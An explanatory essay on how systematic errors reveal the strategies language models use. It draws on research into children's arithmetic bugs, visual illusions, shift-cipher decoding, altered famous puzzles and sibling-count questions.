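# What systematic failures of language models reveal about how they work

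## What can a wrong answer reveal that a right one hides?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue text that a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The best models solve problems that most educated adults can't, but they also get some questions wrong that a child would get right. Many of these mistakes recur in the same form whenever someone asks the same kind of question. Researchers study such repeatable mistakes to find out how a model arrives at its answers, much as vision scientists study optical illusions to find out how people see.

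One example comes from an old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river. The boat is too small for all of them, and the farmer cannot leave the wolf alone with the sheep or the sheep alone with the cabbage, so the job takes several trips. If the boat is big enough for everything, the farmer can cross once. Ullman (2024) noted in *The Illusion-Illusion* that many language models treated this second version as they would the first. Later models have also gotten similar questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

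People tend to react to this in one of two ways. Some conclude that the model cannot think and was only ever repeating text. Others call the question a trick, because it imitates a famous puzzle and a hurried person might fall for it too. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. The first group thinks the wrong answer shows that the model lacks competence, while the second attributes it to poor performance.

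We can also leave that dispute open for now and treat the wrong answer as data about the model's strategy, meaning the procedure it uses to get from input to answer, whether or not the question's author had that procedure in mind. A model that worked from the size of the boat would hardly ever answer a one-trip question with several trips, but a model that matched the question to the famous puzzle and reproduced its solution would do so nearly every time. Ullman compares such failures to error messages, from which a programmer often learns more than from a passing test.

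### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, developers run text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The finished model gives a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

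A text's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gives it, measures the model's preferences more finely than a count of right and wrong answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.6 under another, both answers may count as correct, but the log-probability falls from about −0.11 to −0.51.

Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to work through a chain of thought before it answers. Inside the model, the computation passes through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. None of this is labeled with the strategy the model is using, so researchers have to infer it, and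 the model's answers are the easiest place to start.

### Why errors separate strategies

A model might answer a river puzzle by reproducing the solution to the nearest familiar puzzle, or by working from the stated conditions. On the original puzzle, both strategies lead to the same correct answer, so even a thousand correct answers would give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. The question with the big boat does give a reason, because there the two strategies lead to different answers. When two strategies disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a question can only distinguish between them if at least one of them fails on it.

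Statisticians measure how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another with a likelihood ratio:

P(error pattern given strategy A) / P(error pattern given strategy B)

For example, suppose that a model using A would answer the big-boat question with several trips 80% of the time, and a model using B would do so by mistake 5% of the time. That answer is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely under A as under B. A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 4 for A would multiply them by 16 and get 4 to 1, which raises the probability of A from 20% to 80%. If both strategies solve the original puzzle 95% of the time, a correct answer there has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A correct answer to the big-boat question is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which favours B by nearly five to one.

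The ratio compares only the strategies that someone has thought of. A model might work carefully from the conditions but lose track of the sentence about the boat. That strategy also leads to several trips, so the big-boat question does little to distinguish it from A. A researcher also can't multiply by 16 for every new wording of the question, because the answers to near-copies are not independent.

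### What children's mistakes show

Researchers use the same reasoning when they study children. A child learning English often says "went" correctly for months before starting to say "goed". The correct form "walked" fits two explanations equally well, since the child may have memorised the word or may be adding "-ed" to "walk". Adults do not say "goed", so the child is very unlikely to have memorised it, and the mistake is good evidence that the child has picked up a pattern and is extending it. The mistake does not show what form the pattern takes, because a child with no explicit rule, who goes by resemblance to other verbs, could also say "goed".

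Researchers can trace mistakes more exactly in arithmetic. Around 1980, one group used computer programs to search thousands of pupils' subtraction tests for the procedure behind each child's mistakes. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list dozens of faulty procedures, or "bugs", each a small departure from the correct method. Pupils most often have trouble when the top digit of a column is smaller than the bottom one. For 81 − 38, the correct method borrows ten, so the right-hand column becomes 11 − 8 = 3 and the left-hand one 7 − 3 = 4, which gives 43. A child with one well-known bug never borrows and subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 − 3 = 5 give 57.

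Four of the bugs in Brown and VanLehn's list lead to the following answers on three sums.

| Procedure | 86 − 32 | 80 − 27 | 81 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 54 | 53 | 43 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 54 | 67 | 57 |
| Where the top digit is 0, write the bottom digit | 54 | 67 | 43 |
| Add ten to the top digit, never reduce the next column | 54 | 63 | 53 |
| Do the same, but only where the top digit is 0 | 54 | 63 | 43 |

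All five procedures get the first sum right, so it doesn't help with diagnosis. An answer of 67 to the second sum rules out three procedures, and the other two are about equally likely to produce it. The third sum distinguishes between those two, and even a correct answer can be informative here, because a child who writes 67 and then 43 has trouble with zeros but can otherwise borrow.

One wrong answer could still be carelessness, so Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug only if it reproduced a pupil's exact answers to an entire test. They distinguished bugs from slips, where pupils do something they did not intend. They also tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. In their theory, a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of the method reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking one from zero, and improvises a way round it. A good theory must generate the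 bugs children have but not absurd ones that no child would have. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that their description of the gaps in pupils' knowledge was still inadequate.

Finding the bug is harder than it looks from the table. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report from the same research programme, describes a computer game called BUGGY, in which the program plays a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers set it sums. One team saw that the "pupil" made 17 + 5 equal 13. The team set more sums of the same sort, such as 18 + 6, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit into the column it came from: 7 + 5 is 12, 1 + 2 is 3, and the 1 in front is unchanged. On that theory 21 + 39 should come to 51, but the program answered 15. When the team tried larger numbers, 51 + 1707 came to 21. All these answers fit a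 much cruder procedure, which is to add up all the digits. The two procedures give identical results on 17 + 5 and 18 + 6, so those sums could not show which one the program was using.

A real pupil in the same report shows how a teacher can blame an error on the wrong ability. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, this boy wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. For a good part of the school year, his teacher had thought his arithmetic was random. Given a word problem about a family that had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go, he correctly set it up as an addition but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues found that pupils in general were "remarkably able procedure followers" who often followed the wrong procedure.

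Not all pupils make consistent errors. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer programs built to diagnose subtraction errors failed to do so for about half the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had bugs that nobody had listed, and others may have had no stable procedure. Some wrong answers from language models may also have no neat procedure behind them.

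The subtraction work gives a usable test of whether a failure is systematic. The error must recur under conditions that someone can state, an observer must be able to predict which wrong answer will appear, and the error must occur only in certain cases. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, for example, gets 86 − 32 right, along with every other subtraction in which no top digit is smaller than the one below it. The child's procedure is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer in most cases and a predictable wrong one in the rest. A single screenshot of a chatbot's mistake meets none of these conditions.

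### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known example of an error that consistently goes in one direction comes from vision science. In 1889 Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, described two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards from its ends looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it, as on a double-headed arrow.

People who have measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and know they are equal, still see one as longer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this a central argument for the view that vision is a module, a system that works without access to most of what the person knows. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) traces the argument through Fodor and later writers, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for whom a person can learn to distrust the impression, and so avoid giving the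 wrong answer, but cannot stop having it. The parallel with language models is only partial, since a model produces text and there is no separate report of how things look to it. Still, it suggests that a model's ability to state a fact does not show that the procedure behind a particular answer uses that fact.

Experimenters can also measure the size of an illusion, which makes it much more useful than a bare mistake. They can adjust one of two lines until an observer judges them equal in length, then measure the actual difference. Repeating the measurement with altered figures, other senses or other observers tests rival explanations.

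The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed one such explanation. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded-back fins resemble the near corner of a building. The visual system enlarges what it takes to be farther away, so the line in the "far" corner looks longer. In the famous version, people learn this from living among carpentered walls and right angles. In other explanations, which don't involve corners, people blend the line with whatever is attached to it when they judge its length.

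Amir and Firestone collect a good deal of evidence that the illusion occurs even where there are no corners to see, which the corner account makes unlikely. It persists when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the figure is made only of dots. It also occurs in touch. In a 1992 experiment by Suzuki and Arashida, blindfolded people traced raised versions of the figure with a finger, and the two lines felt equal when one was about 1.3 times as long as the other, compared with 1.28 times for sight. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines chose the one that looks longer to people. Nine children in north India, blind from birth with cataracts, saw the illusion in every variant they were shown shortly after surgery gave them sight.

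The main evidence on the other side comes from the 1960s, when Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and found the illusion weak or absent in some of them. Amir and Firestone point out that Segall's team discarded more than half the participants in some groups, and that other studies found the opposite pattern. Amir and Firestone seem to me to have the stronger case on this illusion.

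[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "On this figure they have the stronger case."]

Whether culture affects perception more broadly is less settled. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a town and villages in Namibia, and reports profound differences in how they see several other illusions.

After more than a century, researchers still don't agree on what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion, and several mechanisms may contribute to it. Measurements have made some explanations much less likely but have not identified the best one. Researchers who try to infer how a language model works from its errors will probably end up in the same position fairly often.

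### Doubts within vision science

Some vision scientists think that their field makes too much of illusions. Oliver Braddick's 2018 editorial, "Illusion Research: An Infantile Disorder?", objected to treating illusions as a category, though not to studying any particular one. He argued that a good theory of the Müller-Lyer figure would not help explain how colour contrast works. One reply is that different kinds of illusion do share some explanations. Even Rogers (2022), who is sceptical of the whole concept, grants in *When is an illusion not an illusion?* that contrast and adaptation effects occur in size, colour and motion. For language models, Braddick's point is a fair warning against a single theory of "why models fail", since a miscounted letter and a failed river-crossing puzzle may have nothing in common beyond being mistakes.

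Rogers goes further, arguing that "illusion" has no coherent definition. An illusion is supposed to be a departure from reality, but "reality" can mean different things, such as the light that reaches the eye or the surface that reflects it, and the same percept can match one and depart from the other. Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, answers that an illusion is an error that observers can verify for themselves, for example by laying a ruler along the Müller-Lyer lines. This definition works well for language models when a question has a checkable answer, but much less well when the question can be read in more than one way.

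Rogers's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that many illusions depend on line drawings or darkened rooms that remove information people normally use, so the errors may reveal little about ordinary sight. In one experiment, observers moved their heads from side to side while looking with one eye at nine glowing discs in an otherwise dark room, and many failed to see which discs were nearer. Rogers and Maureen Graham had already shown that, when the display is richer, people can perceive the shape of a surface from the same cue, the relative motion that head movement produces. The failure with the discs was real and repeatable, but it did not show that people cannot use the cue.

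## How does a pattern of errors point to a strategy?

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one k places later in the alphabet, wrapping from z to a, and the reader decodes the message by moving each letter back k places. With k = 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". The method is the same for every message and every k, so a person who can decode one shift can in principle decode all 25. Language models released in 2023 and 2024 did well on some shifts and messages and very badly on others. The differences were regular enough for researchers to work out a good deal about how the models were decoding.

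### From the training objective to predicted errors

Brown and VanLehn started with pupils' mistakes in subtraction and looked for procedures that would produce them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). They started with what training rewards, which is mostly predicting the next word of internet text, and derived the mistakes a model should make on other tasks. They compare these mistakes to back pain, which people get because they walk on two legs and the mammalian body evolved for walking on four.

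The derivation uses Bayes' rule. A model that decodes a message has to find the output with the highest P(output | input), and this is the same output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate message accounts for the coded text. The second, the prior, measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. In a shift cipher, the likelihood alone should determine the answer, because only one message produces a given coded text and every other candidate has a likelihood of zero. But a model that has learned from examples will have only rough likelihoods, so several candidates remain possible and the prior helps to decide between them.

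In an invented example, suppose a model gives the correct word "chanted" a likelihood of 0.6 and the wrong word "changed" a likelihood of 0.1, but "changed" is 20 times as common in that kind of sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative frequency gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "changed", so the model picks the wrong word. If the model decoded the cipher more accurately and gave "changed" a likelihood of only 0.01, the product for "changed" would be 0.2 and the model would pick "chanted".

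McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where that likelihood is irrelevant. They should also do better on tasks that appear often in the training text, because they have had more examples to learn from. The probability of the input should matter too, but less than the probability of the output. This is because neural networks usually handle unfamiliar inputs well if they resemble familiar ones, while a model's output is nearly always a little uncertain.

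To test the prediction about outputs, the researchers took sentences from a news site, made less likely versions by swapping in odd words, and made very unlikely versions by shuffling the words in those. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became the very unlikely "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded the sentences with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones.

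The input effect was smaller, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly put 21% of the likely sentences and 11% of the unlikely ones into the cipher. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, showed no significant difference between the two.

GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers depended heavily on the size of the shift. It scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts, 13, 1 and 3, and less than 3% on each of the other 22. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and it appears online more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, which is no harder. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

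Tokens seem an unlikely cause of the errors, even though they keep a model from seeing separate letters. In the spelling test in an earlier version of the study, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that each formed a single token. The predictions also held on tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than other numbers. Input probability had a large effect on one task, giving a public figure's date of birth, which a model can do only if it has seen that date in training.

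The wrong answers are also informative. When the correct message was a common sentence with one unexpected word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the common sentence more often than the correct one. On rare shifts, the models often produced well-known quotations. Given a coded sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper, GPT-4 returned "To be or not to be, that is the question" and continued with the speech. Bayes' rule predicts this too. If a model can barely decode the text, all candidates have about the same likelihood, so the prior alone determines the answer.

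In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) created that situation on purpose. They gave strings of random letters to three small models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2) and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible shift. Random letters provide no evidence for one shift over another, yet all three models had clear preferences. The Gemma models favoured small shifts, and the larger of the two put most of its probability on a single one, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher. Llama's preferences were more spread out and included more large shifts.

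McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly do not claim that models are incapable of the hard ones. For that reason they mostly used plain questions, without techniques that would have raised the scores. They also acknowledge that training objectives other than next-word prediction could have these effects, since any system that models the statistics of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a text is. The results therefore support the prediction, but don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

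### Four strategies and the curves they predict

Probability matters, but this alone doesn't establish what a model does with a coded word. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) compared four possible strategies by working out how accuracy would vary with the size of the shift under each.

A model that used symbolic reasoning would apply an exact rule to each letter, so it would be 100% accurate at every shift. A model that relied on memory would do well on shifts common in its training text and badly on the rest, with its highest accuracy at a shift of 13. A probabilistic model would favour answers that are likely text, so at the same shift it would do better on common words than on nonsense.

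The fourth strategy, noisy reasoning, follows the right rule but sometimes slips. If moving a letter by one place is a small step that can go wrong, longer moves go wrong more often. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and m the number of steps per letter. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is

accuracy = (1 − e)^(7m)

A model that always counts backwards needs m = k steps. But the alphabet in a cipher wraps around, so moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. A model that counts in the shorter direction needs only m = min(k, 26 − k) steps.

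If e is 1%, then at a shift of 25, a model that only counts backwards needs 7 × 25 = 175 steps to decode the word and succeeds with probability 0.99^175, or about 17%. A model that counts in whichever direction is shorter needs seven steps and succeeds about 93% of the time. The table gives results for other shifts. It describes the memory strategy in words because that strategy's exact success rate depends on the training text.

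| Strategy | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 12 | k = 13 | k = 20 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy, backwards only | 93% | 81% | 43% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Noisy, shorter way | 93% | 81% | 43% | 40% | 66% | 93% |
| Memorised | high | high | low | highest | low | low |

Shifts of 1 and 3 are almost useless for telling noise from memory because they are easy as well as common. A shift of 13 is much more useful because it is the most common shift but also takes the most steps by the shorter way. Accuracy at 13 should be highest if the model relies on memory, and lowest if it counts the shorter way and risks an error at each step. Large shifts such as 25 separate the two kinds of noisy reasoning.

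### What the models did

Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings from pairs of tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so that differences in tokenisation could not affect the results. They sorted the strings into five bins by their log-probability under GPT-2, an older model. The top bin held words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the bottom one held strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded the strings with all 25 shifts and gave them to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

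When prompted for only the answer, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When given a worked example and prompted to decode one letter at a time in a chain of thought, it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, as expected if it moved each letter in whichever direction took fewer steps and could make an error at each step. But accuracy spiked at 13, where that strategy should do worst. Accuracy also rose with the probability of the correct output, from 26% for the least likely strings to 70% for the most likely. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

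None of the four strategies predicts all of this alone. Symbolic reasoning would not have produced so many errors, and memory does not explain the recovery at large shifts, which are rare online. The letters in GPT-4's chains of thought give further evidence that it was using both directions. When the shift k was between 20 and 23, its wrong letters were often the ones a shift of 26 − k would give. At a shift of 20, for example, it should have moved a letter either 20 places back or 6 forward, but it sometimes moved the letter 6 places back, which is the right distance for the shorter route but the wrong direction.

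When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers from 0 to 25 and asked for the same shifts, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could add and subtract modulo 26. But using numbers removed two difficulties at once. GPT-4 no longer had to convert letters to their positions in the alphabet, and the answer was no longer a likely or unlikely word. In an intermediate version, the prompt listed every letter's position, and GPT-4 converted the letters to numbers, did the sum and converted back. It did a little better than with letters alone, but accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13.

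The spike at 13 could also come from a model confusing the two directions, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. A model that often made this mistake would do better at 13 than at 12 without having memorised anything. We can check this explanation against the counts that Prabhakar and colleagues give for GPT-4's written steps and final answers. Each row below covers 100 strings.

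| Shift and type of string | Answer right after wrong steps | Answer wrong after right steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 34 of 74 | 7 of 26 |
| 13, likely | 55 of 84 | 1 of 16 |
| 4, unlikely | 1 of 79 | 14 of 21 |
| 13, unlikely | 19 of 84 | 9 of 16 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70 of the likely words right, but in 55 of those cases at least one letter in its written steps was wrong. Confusion about direction could affect how often the steps come out right, so it can explain at most the other 15. In some of the 55, GPT-4 probably had most of a common word and filled in the rest. That method helps little with nonsense, yet GPT-4 still recovered nonsense from wrong steps 19 times at a shift of 13, compared with once at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised a second route from the coded text to the answer for a shift of 13, and these counts fit that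 explanation well.

The right-hand column shows the errors that the same habit causes. When the correct answer was nonsense, GPT-4 often worked out every letter correctly and then gave a different answer. For example, if its steps gave S, T, A, Z, it might answer "stay".

The written steps did contribute to GPT-4's answers, however. In another test, the prompt told GPT-4 to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk in place of each one. Its accuracy fell to about what it had been without a chain of thought, and its answers included "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram". But mistakes in the worked example had little effect. GPT-4 did about as well when the example described a shift of 13 but carried out a shift of 14.

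### Measuring several influences at once

Curves can mislead when several influences overlap, so Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. This method estimates how a set of factors, or predictors, changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, which here is whether GPT-4 decoded a string correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this formula, p is the probability of a correct answer, each x is a predictor, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. A predictor with a weight of zero adds nothing once the others are included.

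Three of the five predictors each correspond to a strategy GPT-4 might use. The log-probability of the correct answer should matter if GPT-4 is probabilistic, the frequency of the shift in a large collection of web text should matter if it relies on memory, and min(k, 26 − k) should matter if it reasons noisily and shifts letters in whichever direction takes fewer steps. The fourth predictor, the shift k itself, covers the possibility that the model only counts backwards. The fifth, the log-probability of the coded text, is a control.

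Every predictor except the control had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. With 12,500 answers (100 strings in each of five bins at 25 shifts), even a weak effect can be significant, so it matters more that each effect remained after the regression had allowed for the others. The fitted formula followed the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy, though not its exact values. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's chain of thought was a noisy form of genuine reasoning, influenced by memory and by the probability of the answer.

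### Reasoning models and later tests

The models in these experiments were not reasoning models. After OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of their earlier study with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The new model did much better than its predecessors on most tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

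The effect of task frequency was harder to see, because o1 was close to perfect on both the common and the rare versions of several tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. When accuracy is this high, a difference in difficulty may not show up in the scores. McCoy and colleagues partly addressed this by making the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were unlikely text, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

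They also counted the tokens o1 used. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but reported its length, which researchers can use much as psychologists use response times. The model used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and far more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was almost the same. The counts hardly differed on the other three pairs of tasks.

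McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for likely answers might arise whenever a model generates text, or when a reasoning model chooses between lines of thought and favours one whose conclusion looks plausible. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) provides some evidence for the second possibility. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, asked to decode nonsense words, often doubted its answer because it was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a similar message correctly, but only after long hesitation because the result "does not make sense in English". That was a single message, so it is weak evidence by itself.

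Musawi and Lu also tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. At a shift of 3, it decoded all of the texts made of real words and 28% of those made of nonsense. The scores were 80% and 40% at a shift of 6, and 68% and 32% at a shift of 9. Musawi and Lu take the gap at 3 as a sign that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of real words. But memory alone should produce almost no gap at 6 and 9, which are unusual shifts with little to memorise. A preference for likely answers explains those gaps better, although memory may also contribute to the larger gap at 3. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 texts of each kind.

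All these scores are now out of date. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) ran the seven-letter task on models from 2024 and early 2025, using only the most likely strings. With a simple instruction to work step by step, GPT-4o scored 80% across the 25 shifts, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored between 94% and 98%, depending on its effort setting. Some errors were still systematic. At a shift of 10, for example, GPT-4o often misplaced "s" and "t" in the alphabet. When the prompt asked for a strategy first, o3-mini's score at its highest effort setting fell from 98% to 25%, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed at decoding.

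Models still had trouble with harder ciphers in 2025. In *CipherBank* (2025), a test with a range of encryption methods, the two best models, Claude 3.5 and o1, scored 45% and 41%. By autumn 2026 models were breaking codes that people had failed to break. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve, in six hours, a coded letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the same model broke a German Enigma message after writing its own software to simulate the machine and search for the key.

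McCoy and colleagues had expected programs to help, since a program shifts letters equally well whatever they spell. Even GPT-4o could write code that decoded all of Musawi and Lu's texts when they ran it, although its own answers were often wrong. The successes of 2026 leave little doubt that AI systems can decipher text, but they do not show whether the old error pattern has gone, because a real letter or military message decodes into meaningful language, the kind of answer that earlier models got right most often. A proper test would have a current model decode likely and unlikely messages of equal length without running code, and compare its accuracy and token use on the two kinds.

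### What error patterns leave open

GPT-4's answers fit a mixture of strategies, but mixtures are difficult to identify. An average accuracy of 60% could come from a model that applies one unreliable procedure to every word, or from a model that applies a perfect procedure to only 60% of them. A mixture of enough strategies can also be made to fit almost any curve after the fact, so it helps to write down the predictions before collecting the answers.

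In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested which strategy models follow when they match five items to five values under a list of restrictions. Each puzzle had several correct solutions, so even right answers could show which strategy a model was following. The researchers compared filling in the items in order of their names with starting from the item that has the fewest values left. On new puzzles where the two strategies led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of the answers from the three main models matched the fewest-values rule, and 11% to 16% matched name order.

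This is strong evidence against name order, but it doesn't establish the winning rule. Hou and Tang considered eight search procedures, and even a mixture of all eight accounted for only half to three-quarters of the answers, with random choice covering the rest. They also point out that the item with the fewest values left is always the one that appears most often in the restrictions, so a model could give the same answers by starting with the most-mentioned item, without counting values. Hou and Tang therefore say that their rule "describes outputs, not internal computation". Cheng and colleagues likewise treat the preferences they measured as a summary of a model's behaviour, not as something stored inside it.

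The same caution applies to the small steps in noisy reasoning. GPT-4 wrote only one line for each letter, so its output doesn't show whether it counted through the alphabet. It might instead have learned a table of letter pairs, and learned it best for letters close together in the alphabet. Accuracy would then fall towards the middle shifts and recover at the large ones, as it does for a model that counts. To tell which method the model uses, researchers have to examine its internal computations, as some have done for simple arithmetic.

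## Why do models fail when a familiar question is slightly changed?

An old puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by either zero or three. For every chameleon to become maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow must both reach zero, so they would have to start out differing by a multiple of three. The same reasoning applies if the final colour is purple or yellow, but the starting numbers differ by two, two and four, none of which is a multiple of three.

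In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) wrote easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles, changing as little of the text as they could. In one puzzle, when two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can become the same color. The original has 13 purple chameleons and 15 yellow ones, and showing that the answer is no takes a proof. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. All ten models tested did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79% to 18%, GPT-4o from 75% to 20%, and the reasoning model o3 from 88% to 74%.

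Four people also checked the solutions for leftovers from the original puzzle, such as an assumption or a step that no longer applied. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained leftovers, and 22 of those were almost exactly the original solution. Of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers, 63 contained leftovers.

Malek and colleagues then moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. The logic stayed the same, but the text no longer resembled a famous puzzle. All nine models in this test, including the five below, did better on the reworded questions.

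| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore explains only some of the errors. o1 still got 41% of the reworded questions wrong, so either it had other difficulties or some of the questions were less obvious than intended. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also drafted the new wordings, which may have made the questions easier for models to follow.

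### Changing only the numbers

A question can also change without getting easier or harder. Suppose Alice has four brothers and two sisters, and a model is asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, however many brothers there are. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) call this the Alice in Wonderland problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They gave models four versions of it with different numbers, none above seven.

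GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the question and almost never on another, over 60 attempts at each. This difference appeared under three different sets of instructions, but GPT-4's average of 48% does not show it. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had higher averages, at 59% and 51%, and many other models never got the answer right.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether models failed because they didn't understand families or couldn't add. They kept the problem's opening sentence and changed the question. Asking how many brothers Alice's sister has tests family relations without any arithmetic. Asking how many siblings Alice has takes one addition. Asking how many girls there are in total requires working out that Alice is a girl and adding her to her sisters, which gives M + 1 again. Models that got almost nothing right on the original problem did well on all three control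 questions, and the swings in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared.

These controls rule out the simplest explanations. The question about girls is the most useful because it has the same answer as the original and leaves out only the switch to the brother's point of view. But each control takes fewer steps than the original, and a model can have every skill a problem needs and still fail to combine them. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4 combined them with some numbers and not with others. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably treat the versions as the same problem. They acknowledge that their versions are not very diverse, so it is hard to say which feature of the numbers matters.

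Reasoning models did better, but their scores still varied widely. In a variant about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% over six versions. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's reasoning got 0.3%, although it solved 94% of the problems in MATH-500, a much harder mathematics test. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview varied far less.

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates so they could change the numbers or add irrelevant information. According to Malek and colleagues' summary, both changes lowered the scores of common models. Nezhurina and colleagues find these results less striking because strong models such as GPT-4o still handled the altered problems well.

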